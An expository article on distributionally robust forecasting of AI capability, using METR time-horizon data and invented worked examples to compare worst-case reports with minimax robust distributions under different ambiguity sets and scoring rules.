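# Distributionally robust forecasts of AI capability: reporting a worst case or reporting a robust distribution

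## What does it mean for the model behind an AI capability forecast to be uncertain?

Distributionally robust forecasting is probability forecasting by someone who does not know which probability distribution governs the outcome. An ordinary forecaster settles on one statistical model and reads probabilities off it. A robust forecaster keeps several candidate distributions in play and wants a report that holds up tolerably well whichever of them is true. The methods come from statistics, economics and operations research. AI capability is an awkward subject for them, because the record is only a few years long, climbs steeply, and fits more than one curve. (The word "model" here always means a statistical model. GPT-5 and its like are "AI systems".)

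### From a time horizon to a forecast

The most widely used record of AI capability comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures capability in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI system's time horizon as the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

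To measure it, METR has skilled professionals attempt software tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The horizon h is the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success, because the bracket is zero when t = h and σ(0) is one half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon without relying on this curve. Their horizon at level q is the length t at which p(t) = q, where p(t) is the system's chance of completing a task of length t. GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes.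 Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. People often misread it as the time for which a system can work unattended, but AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeds on roughly a third, always fails on another third, and varies on the rest.

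Forecasting is a separate, second step. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so nothing in the measurement forces them to grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues took the logarithm of each horizon and fitted a straight line to it against release date:

log₂ h = a + b · (release date)

A straight line on this scale is exponential growth, with a doubling time of 1/b. The estimated doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The forecast extends the line. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes about six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, that is 3.7 years, or roughly the end of 2028 starting from o3. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029, because o3 was above the fitted line.

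A date like that is only the middle of a distribution. For most purposes, a crossing probability is more useful. This is the probability that a capability measure passes a stated threshold by a stated date, and it can be read from any forecast that gives percentiles. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had quickened and raised the median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The forecast therefore gave a 20% probability that the horizon would pass about 40 hours by the end of the year.

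Less than two months later, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems had reached horizons of about a human work week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is forty hours, the one-month threshold is just over two doublings away, and the same straight-line arithmetic puts it in the middle of 2027. The 80% interval in the 2025 paper began later, in mid-2028.

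### Three layers of uncertainty

An interval can be too narrow for several reasons, and an example with invented numbers helps to separate them. Suppose the best AI system today has a horizon of 40 hours, and we want to forecast whether any system will pass 160 hours, or two doublings, within ten months.

A forecaster who knows the model exactly is uncertain only about chance events, such as one developer shipping late or another getting an unexpectedly good training run. Suppose horizons double every four months, with normally distributed scatter around that trend and a standard deviation of half a doubling. In ten months the trend gains 2.5 doublings, which is half a doubling, or one standard deviation, more than the threshold requires. The crossing probability is therefore 84%.

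The second layer is uncertainty about the parameters of a trend family, which is a functional form for capability over time, such as exponential, faster than exponential, or saturating. Suppose the forecaster knows that growth is exponential but not how fast it is, and estimates the rate at a quarter of a doubling a month, with a standard error of 0.05. Over ten months, this error contributes another standard deviation of half a doubling. The combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.5²), about 0.71, and the crossing probability drops to 76%.

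The third layer of uncertainty is that the forecaster doesn't know which family of models is right. Growth may speed up from today as AI systems take over more AI research, producing three doublings in ten months, or it may slow from today and produce only 1.75. With the same spread as before, the crossing probability is 92% in the first case and 36% in the second. The forecaster now has three probabilities, 36%, 76% and 92%, and no measurement that favours one of them.

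More measurement shrinks the second layer of uncertainty. When METR enlarged its task suite for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The doubling time is even more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is good evidence about the slope of the trend if a straight line is the right model for it.

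The third layer need not shrink with it. In the example, the three curves coincide at every past date, so running a thousand more tasks on existing AI systems would make the estimate of their shared current value more precise but wouldn't help tell them apart. The curves will eventually diverge enough to distinguish, but by month ten the forecaster will want to know about month twenty, and there will be new curves that agree up to month ten and diverge afterward.

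Two models that the data cannot distinguish can still give different forecasts, depending on the kind of model. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) gives examples of both cases. In vector autoregressions, a standard tool of macroeconomics, the data leave the causal structure open but fix the part that generates forecasts, so the ambiguity is harmless. In models of repeated individual choices, two sets of parameters can match every observed history of length T and still give different forecasts for period T + 1. Forecasts can also differ if a structural break may occur at the moment of forecasting, since even perfect knowledge of the past then leaves a set of possible futures. Trend families for AI resemble these last two cases much more than the first.

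METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the systems released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, and because METR has seen no slowing that would call for an S-shaped curve. METR adds that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a fair reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that an inflection point is near. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* considers faster growth, including a hyperbolic form that goes to infinity at a finite date. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that their plotted intervals include neither.

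### The ambiguity set and two ways to report it

A Bayesian would handle the third layer by putting weights on the families. Equal weights in the example give a single number again, (36 + 76 + 92)/3, or 68%. This is coherent, and a forecaster with good grounds for the weights should probably do it. But Christensen and colleagues note that data do not update beliefs about parameters that fit equally well, so the answer still depends on the starting weights however large the sample grows. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model where capability becomes infinite on some date, and METR's data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior assumption.

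The forecaster can instead keep every probability distribution they are unwilling to rule out. Together these form an ambiguity set. It can be a short list, like the three in the example, or an infinite collection, such as every distribution with a given mean and variance or every distribution close to a best-fitting one. The forecaster has to judge how large to make the set. If it includes every possible distribution, the probability of crossing the threshold can be anything from 0 to 100%.

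A forecaster can report two different things from such a set. A worst-case report bounds one quantity, such as a probability or an expected cost, by giving the largest or smallest value it takes anywhere in the set. A robust distribution is a single distribution that the forecaster offers as the forecast, chosen so that its worst performance over the set is as good as possible. It gives a probability for every outcome it covers, but it need not match what the forecaster believes about any of them.

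In symbols, write 𝒫 for the ambiguity set, P for a member of it and T for the crossing date. A worst-case report on crossing by date t is

max over P in 𝒫 of P(T ≤ t), or the minimum, depending on which end is the bad one.

A robust distribution is the Q that achieves

min over Q of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(Y, Q)],

where Y is what happens, ℓ(Y, Q) is the penalty for having forecast Q when Y happens, and E_P is the average under P. That average is the expected loss.

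### Scores, loss and regret

A badly chosen penalty rewards misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes that a crossing has probability 0.8, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the crossing happens and 0 if not. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they falsely claim to be certain that the crossing will happen, it is only 0.2. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual probabilities.

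The quadratic rule is proper. Its penalty is (y − d)² for a forecast d and outcome y. A forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if the crossing happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.16 when the true probability is 0.8. Changing the forecast to 0.7 or 0.9 raises the average to 0.17.

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.22 if there is a crossing and 1.61 if there isn't, which averages 0.50 when the true probability of a crossing is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 raises that average to 0.54. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% for something that fails to happen gets a penalty of 0.98 under the quadratic rule, which has a maximum of 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule, which has no maximum.

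With a single true probability p, either rule leads to the same forecast, p. With a set of them the forecaster needs a further criterion, and Christensen and colleagues work with two. Minimax loss picks the option whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. Minimax regret picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, where the shortfall is the gap between its expected loss and that of the best option under the true distribution. For the quadratic rule a line of algebra shows how they differ:

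expected loss = p(1 − p) + (p − d)²

The first term is the randomness of the event itself, which nobody can avoid. The second is the regret, which comes from forecasting the wrong number.

In the example, p may be 0.36, 0.76 or 0.92. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 in all three cases, and every other forecast does worse in at least one of them. Minimax loss therefore selects 0.5, even though two of the three candidates put the probability of the crossing above 75%. Minimax regret selects 0.64, the midpoint of the extremes, where the regret is at most 0.28², or about 0.08. A forecast of 0.5 can have a regret of 0.18, but the forecast of 0.64 has a higher worst expected loss, 0.31. Both forecasts are "robust", so a reader who gets one of them without the criterion can't tell whether it limits loss or regret.

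### Worst for whom

A "worst case" can only be defined relative to a particular person's losses. A planner who must have safeguards ready before AI systems reach a month-long horizon fears an early crossing most, so the planner's worst-case report from the invented set is 92%. An investor who has borrowed to build data centres, and needs capable AI to attract customers, fears a late crossing, so the investor's worst case is 36% for the same set, threshold and date. A robust distribution instead protects against a badly scored forecast, and the quadratic rule treats an error on the early side the same as an equal error on the late side.

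As of December 2026, no published forecast of AI capability appears to use either construction. Some work comes close. Kwa and colleagues recomputed the one-month date under several kinds of perturbation and plotted a separate spread for each, and Moss gives separate crossing dates for separate trend families. Neither reports the extreme value over a declared set or solves for the distribution with the smallest worst-case score or regret. Producing such a report for AI means applying general results, proved with other problems in mind, to capability data that METR and others published for their own purposes.

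## What does a worst case over an ambiguity set compute?

The mathematics behind worst-case reports comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research. It deals with decisions that someone must take before learning an uncertain quantity Z, such as the demand for a product or the time horizon of next year's best AI system, when they don't know the distribution of Z either. The method applies the minimax loss criterion to the choice of decision:

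min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

Here x is the decision and ℓ(x, Z) is the resulting loss. The decision can be a forecast, an order, an investment or a safety margin.

### A decision and a guarantee

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place distributionally robust optimisation between two older methods. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimises the expected loss under it. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome in a stated range. It can be too cautious, because the remotest outcome in the range counts as much as any other. They credit the intermediate method to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how a newsvendor should order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 2010 Delage and Ye allowed for errors in the estimated mean and variance, and showed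 how large the ambiguity set must be to contain the true distribution with any desired confidence. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, used a ball of distributions around the observed data, and showed that standard convex optimisation finds the worst case over such a ball for many common losses.

The same invented example illustrates all of these sets. Let Z be the base-2 logarithm of the longest horizon, in hours, of any AI system on some future date. Suppose Z has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so the forecast centres on 32 hours and one standard deviation is a factor of two. The threshold is the one-month horizon, 167 hours. Since log₂ 167 is about 7.38, it is k = 2.38 standard deviations above the mean. If Z is normal, the probability of crossing the threshold is about 0.9%.

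Now suppose a planner has to decide how long the tasks should be on which to test safeguards. Testing costs 1 unit for every doubling of task length beyond 32 hours. Every doubling by which the horizon then exceeds the tested length costs 10. The loss is

(x − 5) + 10 · max(Z − x, 0)

A planner who trusts the normal distribution should test up to the length that the horizon has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. That is about 78 hours, with an expected cost of 1.76. A planner who trusts only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ needs Scarf's formula for the largest expected excess:

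max of E[max(Z − x, 0)] = ½ · (√(σ² + (x − μ)²) − (x − μ))

We then add the cost of testing and minimise the total. This gives a decision, to test up to 81 hours, and a guarantee that the expected cost is at most 3.0, its worst-case value, under every distribution with this mean and variance.

The calculation also gives a worst distribution, which puts 90% of the probability on a horizon of 25 hours and 10% on 256 hours. Nobody would offer this as a forecast, and it changes with the loss. If the loss for each doubling of excess is 50 instead of 10, the planner should test up to 345 hours, and the worst distribution puts 98% on 29 hours and 2% on 4,096 hours. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the worst distribution in Scarf's problem depends on the decision, so no fixed distribution can replace the set while the planner compares decisions. They also describe exceptions. For example, if the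 planner knows the range, mean and mean absolute deviation of Z, one three-point distribution is worst for every convex loss, though not necessarily for a threshold probability, which is not a convex loss.

Sometimes no worst distribution exists. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example where all the nominal probability is at zero and the loss is max(0, z − 1). An imagined adversary who may move probability by an average distance of ε can put a share ε/ρ at a distant point ρ, for an expected loss of ε − ε/ρ. This loss approaches ε as ρ grows but never reaches it, although ε is still a usable guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) similarly has separate optimisation problems for finding a worst-case distribution and for choosing the decision.

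### Moment sets

A worst-case report on a crossing probability involves no decision, so only the inner maximum over the ambiguity set remains. The loss is 1 if the horizon passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is the crossing probability, and the maximum is the largest crossing probability under any distribution in the set.

Take first the moment set of all distributions with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Write Y = Z − 5, so that Y has mean 0 and variance 1 and a crossing means Y ≥ k. For any positive number c, the curve

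((Y + c) / (k + c))²

is at least 1 whenever Y ≥ k, and it is never negative. It therefore lies on or above the loss everywhere, and its average is at least the crossing probability. The average of (Y + c)² is 1 + c², whatever the shape of the distribution, so

P(Y ≥ k) ≤ (1 + c²) / (k + c)²

The right-hand side is smallest when c = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. With k = 2.38, it gives 1/6.68, or 15%, which is more than seventeen times the normal figure.

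One distribution reaches the bound. The curve touches the loss at only two points, Y = k and Y = −1/k, so this distribution must put all its probability there. The mean of zero then fixes the probabilities at 1/(1 + k²) and k²/(1 + k²), which give a variance of exactly 1. In the example, the distribution gives an 85% chance of a horizon of 24 hours and a 15% chance of 167 hours. It differs from the planner's worst distribution, which comes from the same moment set, and from the robust distribution for that set. Kuhn and colleagues prove the version for several uncertain quantities at once, where k becomes the distance, in standard deviations, from the mean to the nearest point of any closed convex region.

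For someone who fears a late crossing, the worst case is the minimum crossing probability, which is zero over this set. A distribution with half its probability on 16 hours and half on 64 hours has the right mean and variance but no chance of reaching 167 hours. The mean and variance alone therefore allow any crossing probability from 0 to 15%.

Delage and Ye's sets are wider still. If the true mean can lie anywhere within 0.2 of 5, and the average squared distance from 5 can be as large as 1.44 instead of 1, the largest crossing probability is 23%.

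More data can remove the extra eight percentage points by giving more precise estimates of the mean and variance. But even if the forecaster knew both exactly and the true distribution were normal, the worst case would still be 15%, although the true probability would be 0.9%. Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set keeps distributions that plentiful data would rule out. The forecaster can add structural conditions, such as a single peak, to exclude the two-point distribution, but each one needs justification.

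### Wasserstein balls

The other common construction starts from a nominal distribution and admits everything close to it. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness by the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

W(P, Q) = min of E|X − Y|

The minimum runs over all ways of pairing an X with distribution P and a Y with distribution Q. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the nominal one. (This is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Other versions average a higher power of the distance travelled.)

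An ambiguity set can exclude the true distribution if its distance only compares how much probability two distributions give to the same outcomes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory. Every distribution in a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample must give positive probability to each exact value in the sample. A continuous distribution gives every exact value zero probability, so if the true distribution is continuous, the ball never contains it.

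In the example, distances are in doublings. A radius of 0.05 allows the whole distribution to shift by 0.05 doublings, which changes every horizon by 3.5% and raises the crossing probability only from 0.86% to 0.98%. It also allows 5% of the probability to move by a full doubling while the rest stays put. The worst case uses the whole radius to move probability where doing so raises the crossing probability most.

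To find it, one can replace the search over infinitely many distributions with a search over a single number λ:

max over P in the ball of E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E[ max over z of (ℓ(z) − λ|z − Ẑ|) ] }

The average on the right is over Ẑ, which has the nominal distribution. Kuhn and colleagues prove the formula for any nominal distribution and any positive radius, under mild conditions on the loss. The number λ is a penalty per unit of distance. The adversary can move the probability at each outcome Ẑ to any other outcome z, and its gain is the loss at z minus λ times the distance from Ẑ to z. If λ is too low, the adversary's best choice moves probability farther, on average, than the radius ε allows. At the right λ, the average distance is exactly ε.

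For a crossing probability, the inner maximum is easy. Probability already above the threshold stays where it is. Probability at a distance d below the threshold gains 1 by moving up to it and costs λd, so it moves only if d is less than 1/λ. The worst case therefore takes the probability closest to the threshold first and works downward until the allowance runs out. If it gets down to u standard deviations above the mean, then

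∫ from u to k of (k − y) φ(y) dy = ε

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral works out as k · [Φ(k) − Φ(u)] − [φ(u) − φ(k)], where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. The worst crossing probability is 1 − Φ(u).

With ε = 0.05, the solution is u = 1.37 and the worst crossing probability is 8.5%. All the probability between 83 and 167 hours, about 7.7% of the total, moves up to 167 hours. With ε = 0.2, u falls to 0.84, the cut-off falls from 83 to 57 hours, and the worst crossing probability rises to 20%. A radius of about 0.13 would reproduce Cantelli's 15%.

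The worst-case crossing probability rises fastest when the radius first increases from zero. A radius of 0.01, equivalent to changing every horizon by 0.7%, raises it to 3.7%, four times the nominal figure. This happens because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and moving probability there from just below uses very little of the radius. Smoother losses are much less sensitive. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of Z, the worst expected loss exceeds the nominal one by at most Lε.

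The planner's testing problem has a loss of this smoother kind. Its slope in Z is at most 10, so a ball of radius 0.05 adds at most 0.5 to the expected loss. The adversary can add the full 0.5 whatever length the planner tests, by raising outcomes that already exceed that length. Because this increase is the same for every length, the best one to test is still 78 hours, as it was under the normal distribution, even though the same radius multiplies the crossing probability by ten. The worst-case expected loss rises from 1.76 to 2.26.

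### Hours or doublings

Every ambiguity set so far has used logarithms, which suit a quantity that grows exponentially. But people also care about averages in hours, and the worst case for such an average can depend entirely on the units used to define the set.

Under the nominal distribution, the expected horizon is 40.7 hours, which is above 32 because the long horizons in the upper tail pull the average up. In the ball of radius 0.05 doublings, the adversary may move 1% of the probability by five doublings, from 32 hours to 1,024, which adds about 10 hours to the average. Moving 0.1% by fifty doublings instead adds 36 trillion hours. Each time the adversary halves the share they move, they may double the number of doublings, and the horizon grows far faster than the share shrinks. So the expected horizon has no upper limit, for this radius or any other above zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and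 Kuhn give a milder example in which the loss is the square of the uncertain quantity, and its worst expected value is infinite even when the nominal distribution puts all its probability on zero.

Measuring the distance in hours avoids the problem. Under the rule for smooth losses with L = 1, moving probability by an average of r hours changes the average horizon by at most r hours.

| Ambiguity set | Largest crossing probability | Largest expected horizon |
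|---|---|---|
| Nominal distribution alone | 0.9% | 40.7 hours |
| Mean and standard deviation fixed in doublings | 15% | infinite |
| Mean and standard deviation fixed in hours | 6% | 40.7 hours |
| Ball of radius 0.05 doublings | 8.5% | infinite |
| Ball of radius 0.2 doublings | 20% | infinite |
| Ball of radius 4.5 hours | 8.5% | 45.2 hours |

All six rows start from the same nominal distribution. For moment sets, changing the units changes the bound on the crossing probability. In hours, the nominal distribution has a standard deviation of 32 and the threshold is 3.95 standard deviations above the mean, so Cantelli's bound is 6%, down from 15% in doublings. For balls, each radius in doublings has a matching radius in hours that gives the same worst-case crossing probability, because the same outcomes are closest to the threshold in both units. The balls of 0.05 doublings and 4.5 hours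 even have the same worst distribution for this question, but their worst cases for the expected horizon are very different.

A forecaster could keep the ball in doublings and cap the horizon. This makes the worst case finite again, but the result mostly reflects the cap. With a cap of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the largest expected horizon in the ball of radius 0.05 is 67 hours. With a cap of 20,000 hours, it is 192 hours.

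### What the guarantee requires

A radius of 0.05 or 0.2 means little without knowing how it was chosen. In the data-driven version of the method, the analyst draws N independent observations from the true distribution and centres the ball on the distribution that puts probability 1/N on each observation. The analyst then makes the radius large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β, say 95%.

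When the ball contains the true distribution, a decision's true expected loss can't exceed its worst expected loss over the ball. This holds for all decisions at once, so it also holds for a decision that the analyst picked after seeing the data. The decision that looks best on a sample usually looks better than it is (the optimiser's curse), but the worst-case figure is still an upper confidence limit on the chosen decision's expected loss on new observations.

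For a single uncertain quantity, the radius that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive is, once N is large enough,

ε = √( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )

with constants c₁ and c₂ that depend on how heavy the tails are. Halving the radius takes four times as much data. With m quantities at once, and m above two, it takes 2^m times as much.

A sample of N independent draws from the normal distribution in the example is, on average, about 1.3/√N doublings away from that distribution. The average distance is therefore 0.2 for about 40 draws and 0.05 for about 660. To guarantee 95% coverage, the radius would have to be larger at either sample size.

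The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that extreme outcomes are rare enough for the average of exp(|Z|^a) to be finite for some a above 1. A normal distribution in doublings satisfies this, but the same distribution expressed in hours does not, because its upper tail is too heavy. In the example, the sampling guarantee therefore covers a ball drawn in doublings, which allows an infinite expected horizon, but not a ball drawn in hours, which keeps the expected horizon finite.

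The second assumption is that the observations are independent draws from the distribution being forecast. A newsvendor with stable demand has something like this in the sales record. A forecaster of next year's longest horizon has observations from earlier years, when horizons were shorter, and needs a trend model to turn them into statements about next year. The theorem covers sampling error around a fixed distribution, so a larger N doesn't help if the distribution changes. Whether any version of the assumption holds for AI data is a separate question.

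### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Critics of worst-case methods say that these methods guard against distributions nobody believes in, and the example supports them. In the moment set's worst case, the horizon is either 24 hours or exactly 167. The ball's worst case puts no probability between 83 and 167 hours, but a positive probability on 167 itself.

Such caution can raise the expected loss substantially. When the penalty is 50 for each doubling of excess, the planner who trusts only the mean and variance tests up to 345 hours, and the planner who trusts the normal distribution tests up to 133. If the normal distribution is right, the cautious planner's expected loss is 3.4 and the other's is 2.4. In return, the cautious planner's worst expected loss is 7.0 instead of 7.8. Many people would turn down that trade. With a penalty of 10, the planners test up to 81 and 78 hours, so the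 difference would hardly matter. How much pessimism raises the expected loss therefore depends on the decision, and the worst-case probability is a poor guide to it.

Defenders of the method reply that the radius is adjustable. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that their theoretical radius is too conservative in practice. The constants are loose, so the ball excludes the true distribution much less often than the stated β. The bound on the loss can also hold when the ball excludes the true distribution. The formula also fixes the radius before the data are seen, although a radius that responds to the data would use them better. They recommend setting the radius by cross-validation, which tries several radii on one part of the data and checks the resulting decisions on the rest, or by bootstrapping, which resamples the data.

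This works well for problems like the newsvendor's, because the analyst can see how each radius would have performed and drop protection that never helps. It works much less well for a threshold that no system has reached. Held-out data contain no crossings, so the forecaster can't use them to tell whether 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2 was the right radius, and those radii give crossing probabilities of 3.7%, 8.5% and 20%. The forecaster must therefore choose the radius by judgement, and a reader who sees only the resulting percentage can't tell how much of it came from that choice.

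## How can a single distribution be robust to a whole set?

The worst-case distributions in the planner's testing problem were not useful as forecasts. A forecaster can get a single distribution worth publishing by using the same minimax criterion to choose it, with a proper scoring rule as the loss.

### Forecasting as a game

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe this as a game between a forecaster and an opponent called Nature. The forecaster announces a distribution Q with density q. Nature, without seeing it, picks a distribution P from the ambiguity set and draws an outcome x from P. Under the logarithmic rule the forecaster then pays −ln q(x). Q can be any distribution, inside the set or outside it, and the forecaster wants the one with the smallest worst expected payment:

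min over Q of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[−ln q(X)]

An easier game helps to solve this one. Suppose the forecaster could see Nature's choice before reporting. Because the rule is proper, they would report P itself, and their expected payment would be the entropy of P:

H(P) = E_P[−ln p(X)]

Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict. It is zero for a certain outcome, 0.33 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0.69 for a fair coin. So in the easier game, Nature's best choice is the distribution in the set with the most entropy.

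Grünwald and Dawid proved that, under very general conditions, the forecaster loses nothing by reporting blind if the set is closed (it contains its own limits) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members). The two games then have the same value, and the maximum-entropy member is the forecaster's best report in both. Topsøe had pointed this out for the logarithmic rule more than twenty years earlier, and Grünwald and Dawid extended it to other losses. People had long used maximum entropy to pick one representative from a set of distributions, but for controversial reasons. The game provides a different reason, which is that no other report guarantees a lower expected penalty.

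Adding all mixtures of a set's members to the set satisfies the convexity condition. This never makes the worst case worse, because the expected penalty under a mixture is an average of the expected penalties under the distributions it combines. Mixtures of the three invented trend families, for example, fill the range of crossing probabilities from 36% to 92%. Entropy in that range is highest at 50%, so the minimax-loss forecast is 50%, as it is under the quadratic rule.

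### The equaliser proof

For moment sets the theorem has a short proof. Let the set contain every distribution under which some quantity t(X) has the average τ, and suppose that one member, P*, has a density of the form

p*(x) = exp(a + b · t(x))

If the forecaster reports P*, the penalty for outcome x is −a − b · t(x). The expected penalty is −a − bτ under every distribution in the set, because they all give t(X) the same average, τ. P* is in the set, so this value must be H(P*). Grünwald and Dawid call such a report an equaliser, because its expected penalty doesn't depend on which of these distributions is true.

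If the true distribution is P*, any other report Q has an expected penalty of at least H(P*), because the rule is proper. The worst case for Q is therefore no better than the worst case for P*, which makes P* the minimax report. P* also has the most entropy in the set, because the entropy of any member is the lowest expected penalty that a report can achieve against it, and reporting P* achieves at most H(P*) against every member.

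### 0.9% and 15% from the same set

In the 167-hour example, where Z is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, the moment set fixes the average of Y = Z − 5 at 0 and the average of Y² at 1. The standard normal density has the form the proof needs, and its penalty is

−ln φ(y) = ½ ln(2π) + y²/2 ≈ 0.92 + y²/2

This averages 1.42 under every distribution in the set. For example, the distribution that reaches Cantelli's bound has an 85% chance of 24 hours and a 15% chance of 167 hours. The normal forecast's loss is 1.01 at 24 hours and 3.76 at 167 hours, which again averages 1.42.

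Grünwald and Dawid work through this case and note that their general theorems don't cover it, because the set includes distributions with no density. The equaliser argument still covers it, provided the forecaster publishes the usual smooth density. Halving the density at exactly 16 and 64 hours would change no probabilities, but it would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the log loss if the true distribution put half its probability on each of those two values.

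So the robust distribution for this set is the normal distribution, which gives a crossing probability of 0.9%. The worst-case report from the same set is 15%.

Widening the forecast as a compromise raises its expected penalty. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 has a crossing probability of 12% and is also an equaliser, but its expected penalty is 1.74 under every member of the set instead of 1.42. The second half of the proof fails for it because it isn't in the set, so it isn't the best report against any member. Publishing Cantelli's two-point distribution would be far worse, because it gives zero density to nearly every outcome and the logarithmic penalty for that is infinite.

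Suppose instead that the forecaster has to report only a probability d that the horizon passes 167 hours. Over the set, the true probability p can be anything from 0 to 15%. The expected penalties are

quadratic: d² + p · (1 − 2d)

logarithmic: −ln(1 − d) + p · ln((1 − d)/d)

Both are straight lines in p. They slope upward when d is below one half and downward when it is above, so the worst p is the largest possible one for a low forecast and the smallest for a high forecast. At d = ½ the lines are flat. Write p_L and p_U for the smallest and largest probabilities in the set. Christensen and colleagues derive the same minimax-loss report for both rules:

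- p_U, if p_U is at most ½
- p_L, if p_L is at least ½
- ½, if the interval contains it

This is the probability in the interval closest to one half, which is also the one with the most entropy. For the interval from 0 to 15%, it is 15%. The robust report has moved from 0.9% to 15%, although the ambiguity set has not changed.

A probability of 0.9% can be right for one score and wrong for the other because the penalty on the full distribution has two parts. One part scores the probability given to the side of the threshold where the horizon lands. The other scores the density at the exact horizon, given that side. If the true distribution is Cantelli's instead of the normal, the normal forecast's expected penalty for the side rises from 0.05 to 0.72. Its expected penalty for the exact horizon falls from 1.37 to 0.70, because the forecast's density within each side happens to be high at Cantelli's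 two points, 24 and 167 hours. The two changes cancel when the full distribution is scored. Scoring only the threshold leaves out the part that improves, so a report of 15%, with a worst expected penalty of 0.42, is then much safer than 0.9%.

The gap between 0.9% and 15% therefore comes from the loss function as much as from the set. A forecaster who publishes a whole distribution is protecting the distribution's average score over all horizons, and the months-long horizons that worry a safety planner make up a small share of that average.

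The worst-case report and the minimax threshold forecast agree here because the whole interval lies below one half and the user fears an early crossing. They differ for the three trend families, where the same user's worst-case report is 92% and the minimax forecast is 50%.

### Scores, units and new information

The robust distribution also depends on which scoring rule the forecaster uses for all the outcomes together. Grünwald and Dawid define a generalised entropy for any loss as the lowest expected loss achievable when the outcome is drawn from P, and show that the distribution in the set that maximises it is usually the minimax report. One of their examples has three possible outcomes and a known mean. To apply it to horizons, suppose Z can only be 4, 5 or 6 (16, 32 or 64 hours) and has a mean of 5.8. The logarithmic rule then gives probabilities of 3%, 15% and 83%, while the quadratic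 rule, summed over the three outcomes, gives 0%, 20% and 80%. A forecaster using the logarithmic rule could never report 0% for 16 hours, because some distributions in the set give that outcome a positive probability and the expected penalty under them would be infinite.

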